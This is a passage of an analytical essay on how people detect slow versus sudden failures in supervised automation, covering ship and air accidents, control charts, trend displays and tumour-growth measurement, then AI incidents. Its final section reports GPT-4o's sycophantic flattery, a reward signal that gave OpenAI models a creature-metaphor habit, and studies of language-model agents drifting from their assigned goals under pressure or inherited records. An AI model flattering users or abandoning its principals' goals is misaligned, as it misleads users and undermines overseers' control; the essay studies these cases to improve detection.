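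A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and could have revealed the drift. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. If the drift was steady, the ship was more than 14 miles off track by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

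The crew also missed or dismissed several other signs that evening:

- At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away from the right one, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye.
- From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights that ships in the lanes cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.
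- The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track.
- Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again did nothing.

The depth alarm might have warned the crew 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero.

The slow drift explains why nobody noticed the ship leaving its track, but it can't explain why an officer ignored unfamiliar lights. He trusted the map, which showed the ship on course. At 22:20 the ship suddenly veered to port, then sharply to starboard, and heeled over. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

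### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997 an Embraer 120, a twin-propeller airliner, was descending through cloud toward Detroit with 29 people aboard. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) found that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably formed on the wings. In wind-tunnel tests the ice was generally no more than a quarter of an inch thick and hard to see.

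Investigators used a simulator to estimate how much extra drag would reproduce the recorded flight. At 15:48 the estimate was zero. Two minutes later it was about a quarter of the drag of a lowered landing gear, and by 15:53:42 it had reached about three-quarters. Some of the later increase came from the aircraft's higher nose angle relative to the airflow.

In steady flight, a loss of speed or the need for more power might have alerted the pilots to the drag. But air traffic controllers kept telling them to descend, turn and slow down, so they had no steady speed or power setting to use as a reference. The autopilot also masked the change in how the aircraft handled.

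At 15:54:10, during a left turn, the autopilot began turning the control wheel to the right, but the left bank continued to steepen. According to the NTSB, the visible cues were subtle and lasted about 15 seconds. Until about eight seconds before the pilots lost control, the wheel moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank stayed within 30 degrees. At 15:54:21 the captain pointed out the low-speed indicator. Three seconds later the bank passed 45 degrees and the autopilot disconnected itself. Without its correction, the aircraft rolled to about 140 degrees in less than two seconds, and everyone aboard died in the crash.

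The NTSB thought pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel in time. Van den Eijkel's pilots noticed ice at most slightly sooner when they flew by hand. Even a small advantage might have mattered here, because pilots in the simulator kept control if they added power three seconds earlier. The stall warning was little help because its designers had not allowed for ice, which makes a wing stall sooner.

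The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA, for inadequate standards on flight in ice and for not requiring adequate minimum speeds. It listed the pilots' decision to fly slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted as a contributing factor.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

On 9 January 2021 a Boeing 737 was climbing out of Jakarta when its autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers, tried to reduce power. The right lever stuck, so the autothrottle kept pulling the left one back to compensate. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2021), the preliminary report by Indonesia's accident investigators, puts the start of the left lever's movement at 14:38:42. The autopilot was off by 14:40:05, according to Tempo's *Flight SJ182; NTSC Report Finds Autothrottle Anomaly*.

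A summary of the final report, *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, describes what the pilots could have seen in those 83 seconds. The thrust levers moved apart, and the left engine's fan speed fell from about 92% to 35% while the right engine's stayed at 92%. The pilots had selected a right turn to a heading of 75 degrees, but the aircraft reached only 46 degrees before it began to turn left. The attitude indicators showed the bank changing from right to left.

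The pilots showed no sign of noticing until an automatic "bank angle" warning sounded at 37 degrees of left bank. The captain then turned the control wheel to the left for four seconds, which made the bank steeper. Investigators thought he may have assumed the aircraft was banking too far to the right, the direction he had selected. All 62 people aboard died.

The alarm alerted the captain to the problem but did not indicate which way to turn. A pilot who had watched the bank change would have known. Slow onset can therefore delay diagnosis as well as detection, because a crew that misses a problem developing has to work out its cause with little time left.

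The autothrottle also had a monitor that should have disconnected it when the thrust became uneven. The monitor acted too late, probably because of a faulty signal about the position of a panel on the wing.

The failure had a close precedent. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists an Airbus A310 that crashed near Bucharest in 1995 after its right throttle jammed and its left one slowly moved to idle. The aircraft banked to about 170 degrees, and the crew made only small rudder and elevator movements until seconds before impact.

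### Sudden failures

The crew of Air France 447 noticed at once when their autopilot disconnected. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and a second later one pilot announced that he had the controls. He pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

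The table compares how long each crew took to notice the problem with how long they had left. The times for the slow accidents are calculated from the published clock times.

| Accident | Time from onset to first sign of noticing | Time from noticing to impact or grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | 33 hours 28 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Comair 3272 | About 4½ minutes | 19 seconds |
| Sriwijaya Air 182 | About 80 seconds | About 25 seconds |
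| Air France 447 | 1 second | 4 minutes 22 seconds |

In the slow accidents, most of the available time had passed before anyone noticed the problem. The Air France pilots still had almost all of their time left, but they did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. French investigators concluded that startle, the brief disruption of thought and action caused by a sudden surprise, played a major role. The evidence is indirect, because recordings capture what pilots say and do but not why. Still, startle is a plausible danger of sudden failures. Slow failures may avoid it, at least until an alarm or a disconnecting autopilot makes their effects sudden too.

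A sudden alert can also mislead. In a 1996 case that Gawron describes, the pilots of a Fokker 100 taking off from São Paulo received a false alert that the autopilot had disconnected. In fact, the right engine's thrust reverser, which slows the aircraft after landing, had deployed. In another accident that year, the crew of a Boeing 757 with a faulty airspeed reading received warnings that they were flying too fast, and then that they were flying too slowly. The contradiction apparently confused them, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

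The crew of Qantas 72 handled a sudden failure well. In October 2008, faulty sensor data caused the flight-control computers of their Airbus A330 to pitch the nose down abruptly off Western Australia. The captain pulled back on his control stick, and the plane lost about 650 feet before he recovered. The nose dropped again a few minutes later. The crew recovered again and diverted to the nearest suitable airport. Australian investigators judged their response timely and appropriate.

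The Qantas pilots did not know what had caused the failure, but they did not need to, because raising the nose was the right response whatever the cause. They reacted quickly but could not prevent all the harm. The first drop threw people against the ceiling, and at least 110 passengers were injured.

### What accident reports leave out

Crews who catch slow failures in time rarely appear in accident reports. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 slow failures and ten end in crashes. The crews in the other 990 flights might all have noticed early, or many might have noticed late and been lucky. The ten accident reports would look the same either way.

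Some of these missing cases appear in the background of the reports. The NTSB compared Comair 3272 with a later flight, Westair 7233, in which the same type of aircraft also collected ice. Westair's speed stayed below its target for about 3½ minutes, compared with 10 seconds for Comair. But the Westair pilots felt a shudder and disconnected the autopilot themselves before the aircraft rolled. They lost 600 feet before regaining control. The crew whose speed stayed low for longer survived, so a fatal outcome does not show that a crew was unusually slow to notice.

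The data recorder on Sriwijaya's 737 had also logged seven earlier cases of uneven thrust levers. In one, the aircraft banked 41 degrees to the left with the same captain in command. None of the pilots entered these events in the technical log, though the logs did contain 65 reports of autothrottle problems since 2013, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). These records don't show how quickly the earlier crews noticed the uneven thrust.

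There are better records for the sudden failure on Air France 447. French investigators studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and none of those crews lost control. The accident shows that a crew can notice a sudden failure at once and still crash, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

Hindsight is a separate problem. Investigators know how an accident ended, and psychological experiments since the 1970s have found that knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable. The NTSB wrote that the Royal Majesty's second officer should have been concerned as soon as he failed to see the second buoy. He thought the radar might have missed it, which would not have mattered if the ship was on course. The NTSB did allow for his beliefs in one instance. Fishermen had tried to radio a cruise ship about its position, and the NTSB considered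 it reasonable that he did not respond, because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he thought he was.

Like experimenters, investigators have to infer when people noticed a problem from what they say or do. On a recording, a pilot who silently notices something odd and waits to see whether it passes looks the same as one who notices nothing, and investigators can't question pilots who died. The detection times in the table are therefore upper limits.

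Reviews of many incidents can reduce the influence of a single dramatic case. Gawron summarises a 1996 FAA review that classified reports by type of problem. Incorrect settings appeared in 28% of reports, improper use of systems in 15% and confusion about the automation's mode in 6%. These categories do not separate slow failures from sudden ones, since a wrong setting can send an aircraft off course quickly or gradually. The FAA team also suspected that the 6% was too low because "it is difficult to report what one is not aware of". Voluntary reports should undercount unnoticed slow failures for the same reason.

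Routine flight recordings could provide a better count because they capture failures whether or not anyone notices them. Analysts could find every case of uneven thrust, for example, and measure how long the crew took to respond. For a fair comparison, they would also have to count sudden failures on the same aircraft. Sriwijaya Air had such recordings, but it analysed only a small proportion of its flights and went three months without downloading any data.

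## Tests of warnings, trend displays and fixed references

A slow failure gives a supervisor no sudden signal, but designers can create one with an alarm that sounds when the deviation reaches a set size. They can also display the trend, or how much the automation is compensating, so that people don't have to remember earlier readings. A third option is to compare every reading with a fixed reference. Researchers have tested versions of each, generally without comparing slow and fast forms of the same failure. The tests therefore show what helps people notice change, but not whether it helps more when the change is slow.

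### Alarms at a set deviation

If a failure drifts at rate r, an alarm set at a deviation of c sounds after a time c/r. In a cold store that warms by 0.1 °C an hour, an alarm set 2 °C above the starting temperature sounds after 20 hours, whether or not anyone remembers yesterday's temperature. A slower drift takes longer to reach the limit, but the alarm still sounds when it does.

Lecture slides from MIT describe a hospital trial that Rind and Safran published in 1992. A computer looked for patients whose creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, had risen by more than 0.5 milligrams per decilitre. If such a patient was taking a drug that depends on the kidneys or can damage them, the computer emailed the doctors. Doctors responded sooner and patients did better than in periods without the emails. Because the trial compared periods rather than randomly chosen patients,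 other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the improvement.

Alarms are less useful when most of them are false or trivial. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, collected about 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships over roughly 48,000 hours, or more than 800 an hour. It found that an overwhelming number of the alarms were a nuisance. Stanton and Baber cite an earlier finding in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling* that as few as 1% of alarms may be genuine.

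False alarms also slow people down when a fault is real. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances on a simulated ship, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students checked each subsystem and made them slower to solve problems. The students also tended to deal with one disturbance at a time, which worked badly when a fault spread.

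### Adding up small departures

An engineer who sets an alarm limit has to choose between missing small failures and raising false alarms. The Shewhart control chart, a standard tool in factories, tests each reading separately and signals when one falls more than three standard deviations from the target. A chart that uses the CUSUM method described earlier adds up small departures in the same direction.

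The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the arithmetic. Each reading adds y − k to the total, where y is how many standard deviations the reading is above the target and k is a constant. The threshold is again h. A second total tracks readings below the target. A common setting is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which matches the ideal observer who expects a shift of one standard deviation and uses a threshold of 5 nats.

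In the chapter's example, the target is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. After the seventh reading, the true average rises by about 6.5.

| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above target | Running total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

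Reading 8, for example, adds 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.45 to the total of 0.14. The total passes 5 at reading 12, the fifth reading after the shift. The Shewhart chart never signals in the example's 15 readings, because none is much more than two standard deviations above the target.

The chapter also gives the average number of readings before each chart signals. With no shift, every signal is a false alarm.

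| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative-sum chart detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. Tightening the Shewhart limits to two standard deviations would cut that chart's delay from 44 readings to about 6, but would cause a false alarm about every 22 readings. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so factories often run both.

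These figures are for sudden shifts. A Shewhart chart with the usual limits would take about 90 readings on average to detect a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per reading, compared with about 67 for the ideal observer. Adding up evidence helps less here because the deviation keeps growing until a single reading is enough to detect it.

Even good charts produce frequent false alarms when a supervisor monitors many of them. With 50 independent instruments, each read once a minute, Shewhart charts would give a false alarm about every seven minutes and cumulative-sum charts about every nine.

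A 1995 test compared five anaesthetists with a statistical indicator of this general kind. The anaesthetists looked at 40 series of simulated blood pressures and reported when the pressure began to change. The indicator was a program that forecast each reading from earlier ones and signalled when its forecasts kept missing in the same direction. The anaesthetists caught 85% of the changes, after an average of 162 seconds, and the program caught 94%, after an average of 140 seconds.

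The difference between the program and the anaesthetists was not statistically significant, and one anaesthetist did better than the program. The program's figures also come from the best of many settings, so they overstate its performance. Because its forecast is based on recent readings, the forecast follows a slow drift, and the program could miss the drift just as a person with a moving baseline could. ANZCTR's *Assessing the accuracy of an expert monitoring system* (2025) registers a trial of similar software, which looks for early signs of trouble during routine surgery.

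### Showing the trend

A graph of past readings lets people see a drift without having to remember earlier values. In five simulation experiments published in 2009, anaesthetists noticed changes sooner when past readings were shown as a graph than as numbers. The difference disappeared when both displays included the same number of past readings, so the graph may have helped mainly because it showed more of them. Adding variables or making the graph shorter slowed people down, and graphs did not improve accuracy.

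Other tests of medical displays have had mixed results. In a student thesis, van Amsterdam found no difference in response time between anaesthesia monitors with and without trends. Participants misidentified more than 40% of the complications, so the task may have been too difficult to reveal a benefit. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, reports that participants using a graphical display of the lungs detected and treated two of five breathing problems significantly faster. They made more wrong diagnoses in two of the others, though that difference could have been due to chance.

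In process control, displays seem to help more when they show the rate of change directly. In *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011) added this rate to ordinary trend graphs as either a number or a line. Students in a simulated plant performed better with these cues, especially the line. In another experiment, with a simulated power plant, showing past trends shortened response times whether or not the display also showed predictions.

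In *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, Smallman and Cook (2013) argue that ordinary alarms encourage operators to wait for trouble. They designed a small icon for each process value. A bar shows how far the value is from normal, a triangle shows which way it is moving, and a bold outline means it is getting worse. The icon changes before the value reaches its alarm limit.

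A later experiment compared these icons with plain numbers and trend graphs while people monitored 4, 12 or 24 values. People using numbers or graphs mostly reacted to problems late, but with the icons they detected problems earlier and could effectively oversee nearly five times as many values. The company developing the icons helped pay for the research, so an independent test would be useful. The result makes sense, though, because someone with 24 graphs has to inspect each one and judge its slope, while the icons show the trend at a glance.

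### Showing the automation's effort

A trend display of the controlled value does not show a fault while automation is masking it. Control Global's *Advanced displays improve process safety* proposes adding a second trend bar beside that value to show what the controller is doing to hold it steady and what it normally does. On China Airlines 006, such a display would have shown the control wheel moving toward its limit while the wings were still nearly level. The article offers the idea as design advice and reports no test of it.

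In the closest controlled test, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018, *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*) had 22 students supervise a simulated ship that a computer held in position with thrusters. The display showed nine values: the power of two thrusters, the angle of one of them, and six readings of the ship's position and roll, the wind and the waves. Partway through each scenario, up to six values began to change at different speeds, or a value froze. About two minutes later an alarm sounded, and the students had to choose one of six responses, from doing nothing to detaching the ship.

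In some scenarios, arrows appeared beside values that had changed significantly. Among students who had spent the two minutes on another task, the arrows raised correct responses from 58% to 78%. These students also responded about 2.5 seconds faster with the arrows and reported less mental effort. But they still took 24 seconds to respond, compared with about 15 for students who had watched the display throughout without arrows.

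The arrows did not help students who had watched throughout. These students chose correctly 80% of the time without arrows and 70% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some complained that the arrows distracted them. Van der Kleij and colleagues also conclude that the arrows increased these students' workload, but the increase was only 3 points on a 150-point scale, and they report no direct test of it.

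The experiment measured how well people assessed the situation after an alarm, not how soon they would have noticed a change without one. It also didn't separate the effect of showing thruster power from that of marking other changes. An arrow appeared only if a value changed by more than a set amount within five seconds, so a slower drift would never have produced one, however far it went.

Another aid lists recent changes in a table linked to a map. It helped students whose only task was to spot changes among aircraft in a simulated airspace. But when Vallières et al. (2016) tested it with people who also had to protect their own ship, it made them more likely to miss changes. The list takes time to read, which may explain why it did not help people who had other work.

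### Comparing with a fixed reference

Some operators make their own references. Smallman and Cook report that drone operators write starting values on their screens to compare with later ones, and that nuclear plant operators print copies of their displays and note readings on them.

Systematic comparison can help doctors detect slow tumour growth. Low-grade gliomas are brain tumours that can grow slowly for years, but doctors usually compare scans by eye and rarely have time to look back through the whole series. In *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without longitudinal volume measurements*, Fathallah-Shaykh, DeAtkine and colleagues (2019) measured each tumour's volume on every scan, starting from a baseline, and used a statistical test to find the first significant change. Seven physicians then reviewed the results.

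Doctors had already found growth by eye in 34 of the patients. The measurements showed it earlier in 29 of them and at the same time in the other five. Among the 29, the median detection time was 14 months with measurements and 44 months by eye. The tumours had grown by a median of 57% when the measurements showed growth and 174% when doctors saw it. The measurements also showed growth in 13 of 22 patients whose tumours doctors had considered stable. One of these patients then chose surgery, but the surgeon could remove only part of the tumour. The surgeon thought all of it could have been removed when the measurements first showed growth.

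The aid combined precise measurement, a statistical test and a fixed baseline, so the study can't show how much the baseline contributed. The physicians agreed with the program every time, but they saw its result before giving their own opinions, so their agreement is weaker support than independent judgements would be.

*Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas with and without artificial intelligence-measured longitudinal volume* (Fathallah-Shaykh, Sotoudeh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on what appear to be the same patients, using AI to measure the tumours. When physicians corrected the AI's measurements, the method detected growth a median of 21 months earlier than doctors had by eye. Without those corrections, it wrongly reported growth in 4 of 16 stable cases and missed it in 4 of 48 growing ones. At least one author is affiliated with the AI's maker.

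### When references and alarms fail

A fixed reference must be accurate. Scans change as the brain heals after surgery, so the glioma researchers used the first low point in tumor volume after the operation as their baseline. An earlier scan could have overstated the starting volume and hidden later growth.

The reference must also measure whatever is drifting. In one glioma patient, the slices in which the tumour was largest looked unchanged after a year, but the tumour had grown in other slices. A doctor who measured only those largest sections would have missed the growth. Similarly, the officers of the Royal Majesty plotted the ship's position every hour from the receiver that had failed, so their plots could not reveal its error.

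Repeatedly resetting a reference can hide a drift. Suppose a technician resets a chart's target every 20 readings to the average of the last 20. If the readings drift upward by 0.01 standard deviations each time, their true average never gets more than about 0.3 standard deviations above the current target. A cumulative-sum chart that subtracts 0.5 from every reading will then show no steady build-up, even after the instrument has drifted by 10 standard deviations. Each reset looks reasonable because the change since the last one is small.

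An average of recent readings can reveal a shift if it is compared with a fixed target. The control-chart textbook describes a chart that does this, moving the average 20% of the way toward each new reading. It detects a shift of one standard deviation about as fast as the cumulative-sum chart, with the same rate of false alarms. A person with a moving baseline computes much the same average but uses it as the target.

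Finally, somebody has to notice the alarm and respond correctly. The Eastern 401 crew did not respond to their altitude chime, and a general caution light did little to speed up the pilots in Vreuls's experiment. The review *The Use of Head-Worn Displays for Vital Sign Monitoring* describes a test in which anaesthesiologists supervised six operating rooms. They noticed 7% of alarms with ordinary monitoring and 67% when a head-worn display also showed them.

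Advice on what to do can help, but people may follow it too passively. In a second experiment in *Fault management in supervisory control*, 30 maritime students each used one of two tools that gave the same advice. One required them to enter the symptoms first, while the other displayed the recommended action without this step. Students with the second tool took more incorrect actions.

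## Records of AI systems whose behaviour changed

Doctors can compare a tumour with its earlier volume, but a chatbot's answers are harder to check against a correct value. The companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants change them often and sometimes accidentally make them worse. Several have published accounts of when a change began, when users complained and when engineers found the cause.

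The companies wrote these accounts of their own mistakes, and the accounts leave out any change that nobody noticed. But they include the date each fault began, so they give at least a rough idea of how long it took to detect.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT chatbot, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

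According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could clearly see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, four days after the release started.

Before the release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers noticed the change and said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' reactions were positive.

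OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened another training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also used such ratings to judge A/B tests. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the preference that helped cause the fault would also have improved the test results. The Royal Majesty's hourly plots had a similar weakness, because they came from the same receiver that had failed. OpenAI had no test before release that measured sycophancy itself.

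### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults worsened the answers of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic explained them on 17 September in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The first fault begins and affects about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 |
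| 25–26 August | Two more faults begin |
| 29 August | A routine change to the sharing of traffic sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints surge |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the change behind the second fault |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverses the third change for one model |
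| 12 September | Anthropic reverses the third change for another model |

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate late in the month, as the reports became more frequent and persistent. When complaints surged on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day. Its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), indicates that the company opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began.

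The first fault began abruptly on a single day, stayed small for 24 days and then grew as much as twentyfold within two days. Complaints surged on the day the growth began. The four-week delay in discovering the fault therefore fits a failure that was too small to notice better than one that developed too gradually.

The number of answers needed to detect misrouting depends heavily on the share of requests misrouted. Suppose, for illustration, that users find 5% of normal answers bad and 50% of misrouted ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then raises the share of bad answers to about 5.4%, and misrouting 16% raises it to about 12%. With the 5-nat threshold used earlier, the ideal observer would need about 37,000 answers to detect the first rise and about 130 to detect the second.

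Few people see 37,000 answers in a month. A company with millions of users handles far more, but it can use them to detect faults only if it knows which ones are bad. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers may read conversations, which made the faults harder to find and reproduce.

The misrouted answers were also unevenly spread, because once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. On the same invented figures, somebody who got every answer from a wrong server would need only about six answers to detect the fault, while most other users would see nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic therefore received contradictory reports. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*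 (2025) quotes the company as calling them "a confusing mix".

More of the harm may have occurred in the last six days than in the long early stage. Assuming steady traffic, the last six days affected more requests than the first 24 if the average share of requests affected in those six days was above 3.2%, a fifth of the peak. Anthropic has not published that average.

Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users reported. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid some of the problem.

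A workaround had hidden the third fault for months. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then choosing at random among the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that the most probable choice sometimes dropped out of the calculation, so they added the workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed the third fault, a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable choices. The bug affected answers inconsistently, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

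### Complaints about coding assistants

Complaints about a system can increase without there being one serious fault. After OpenAI launched a new model for its coding assistant Codex in September 2025, more and more users said that Codex was getting worse. Staff saw no sign of this in their own work or in the main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the rest of the Codex team, describes a week of full-time investigation. The team reran tests on past releases of the program and on two months of changes to its instructions, and found that neither explained a decline.

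They did find several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Another problem came from the way people used Codex. When a conversation grows too long, the model summarises it and starts again from the summary. In tests, performance fell as these summaries accumulated in a session. A growing share of users' sessions contained them, and users were also connecting more outside tools. Some users may therefore have experienced a gradual decline even though the model itself had not changed. Others may have raised false alarms, as many of Tan's participants did about aids whose accuracy was steady.

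Claude Code drew similar complaints in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before each answer, by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

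These periods are longer than the time it took to detect the changes. Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product, and users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic's own tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, which it had accepted in return for faster answers. So most of the 34 days passed after people had noticed, while the company decided what to do.

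The effects of the second change got worse within each affected session. If a user left a session idle for an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so Claude went on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users reported forgetfulness and repetition. An unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it, and a separate internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

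The third change had passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found a 3% drop in quality on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set of tests.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A series of sudden changes can look gradual to someone who sees only the overall level of complaints. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation or reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

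InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) describes an outsider's analysis based on stored records rather than impressions. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing about 235,000 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it toward editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found.

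A later fault in Codex seems to have ended sooner. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes posts from May 2026 in which the head of Codex acknowledged complaints one day and announced fixes the next. He mentioned two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance. OpenAI gave no details, so it is unclear whether this fault was easier to notice or engineers had become quicker at finding causes.

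### A habit that grew from release to release

None of these faults developed slowly over months. The closest case to a slow drift is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and did so more often with later releases.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

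After the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger rise in mentions of goblins. A second analysis traced it to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had been trained with a reward that tended to favour answers with creatures in them. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in other answers. The habit also spread to the model's ordinary style, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training material.

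OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, about four months after its first measurement. GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often. Employees noticed this as soon as they tried the model in Codex.

The goblin case gives little support to the idea that people's sense of normal shifts along with a gradual change. People noticed the habit early, and it became easier to notice as it grew. They were slow to investigate because a single mention of a goblin is harmless, which gave them little reason to look for the cause. A harmful habit might have prompted a faster investigation, but it might not have involved a distinctive word that people could count.

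### Agents that drift from their goals

Language models also work as agents that carry out long tasks in many steps. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents keep to their original goal. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but no direct instruction to switch.

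The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. With a brief statement of the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful statement reduced drift in all four models. In the hardest setting, the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

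Later models did much better in a similar test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). Every model except GPT-4o mini, an older model, showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But some of these models continued in the same direction when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Models that reason before answering resisted better. In a harder version, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

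An agent that takes over a bad record treats its predecessor's choices as a guide to what is normal, which resembles acquiring a moving baseline. But the effect depended strongly on the task. Menon and colleagues got different results when agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room. Vague instructions also explained part of the drift in some models.

Arike and colleagues measure drift by adding up investments over the whole run, while Menon and colleagues score each step separately. If an agent with the same budget at each step followed its goal for 20 steps and then the opposite goal for 10, it would finish with a score of about a third on the first measure but could score 1 on the second. An overseer who watched only the running total would see this sudden change of goal as a slow decline.

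Both studies used a formula, not a human overseer, to detect the drift. The formula works because the researchers had sorted the stocks into two groups, one for each goal. Somebody supervising a real fund would have to infer the agent's goal from its trades or explanations. The experiments therefore show that agents can drift, but they provide no human detection times to compare with those from simulators. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that drift could reduce success at long tasks by 42% and make people intervene 3.2 times as often, but these figures come from a simulation and are not evidence of what happens in real use.

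### What carries over from cockpits

A slight decline in an AI system most closely resembles the failures in the decision-aid experiments, because its only sign is again more frequent bad answers. Participants in those experiments checked every answer, whereas a person supervising an agent may check only a few. One user quoted by InfoQ thought a drop in quality was obvious in conversation but stayed "silent until 3 tasks downstream" in automated work. This is one person's opinion, but it agrees with the gauge experiments, in which people detected failures well until they had other work to do.

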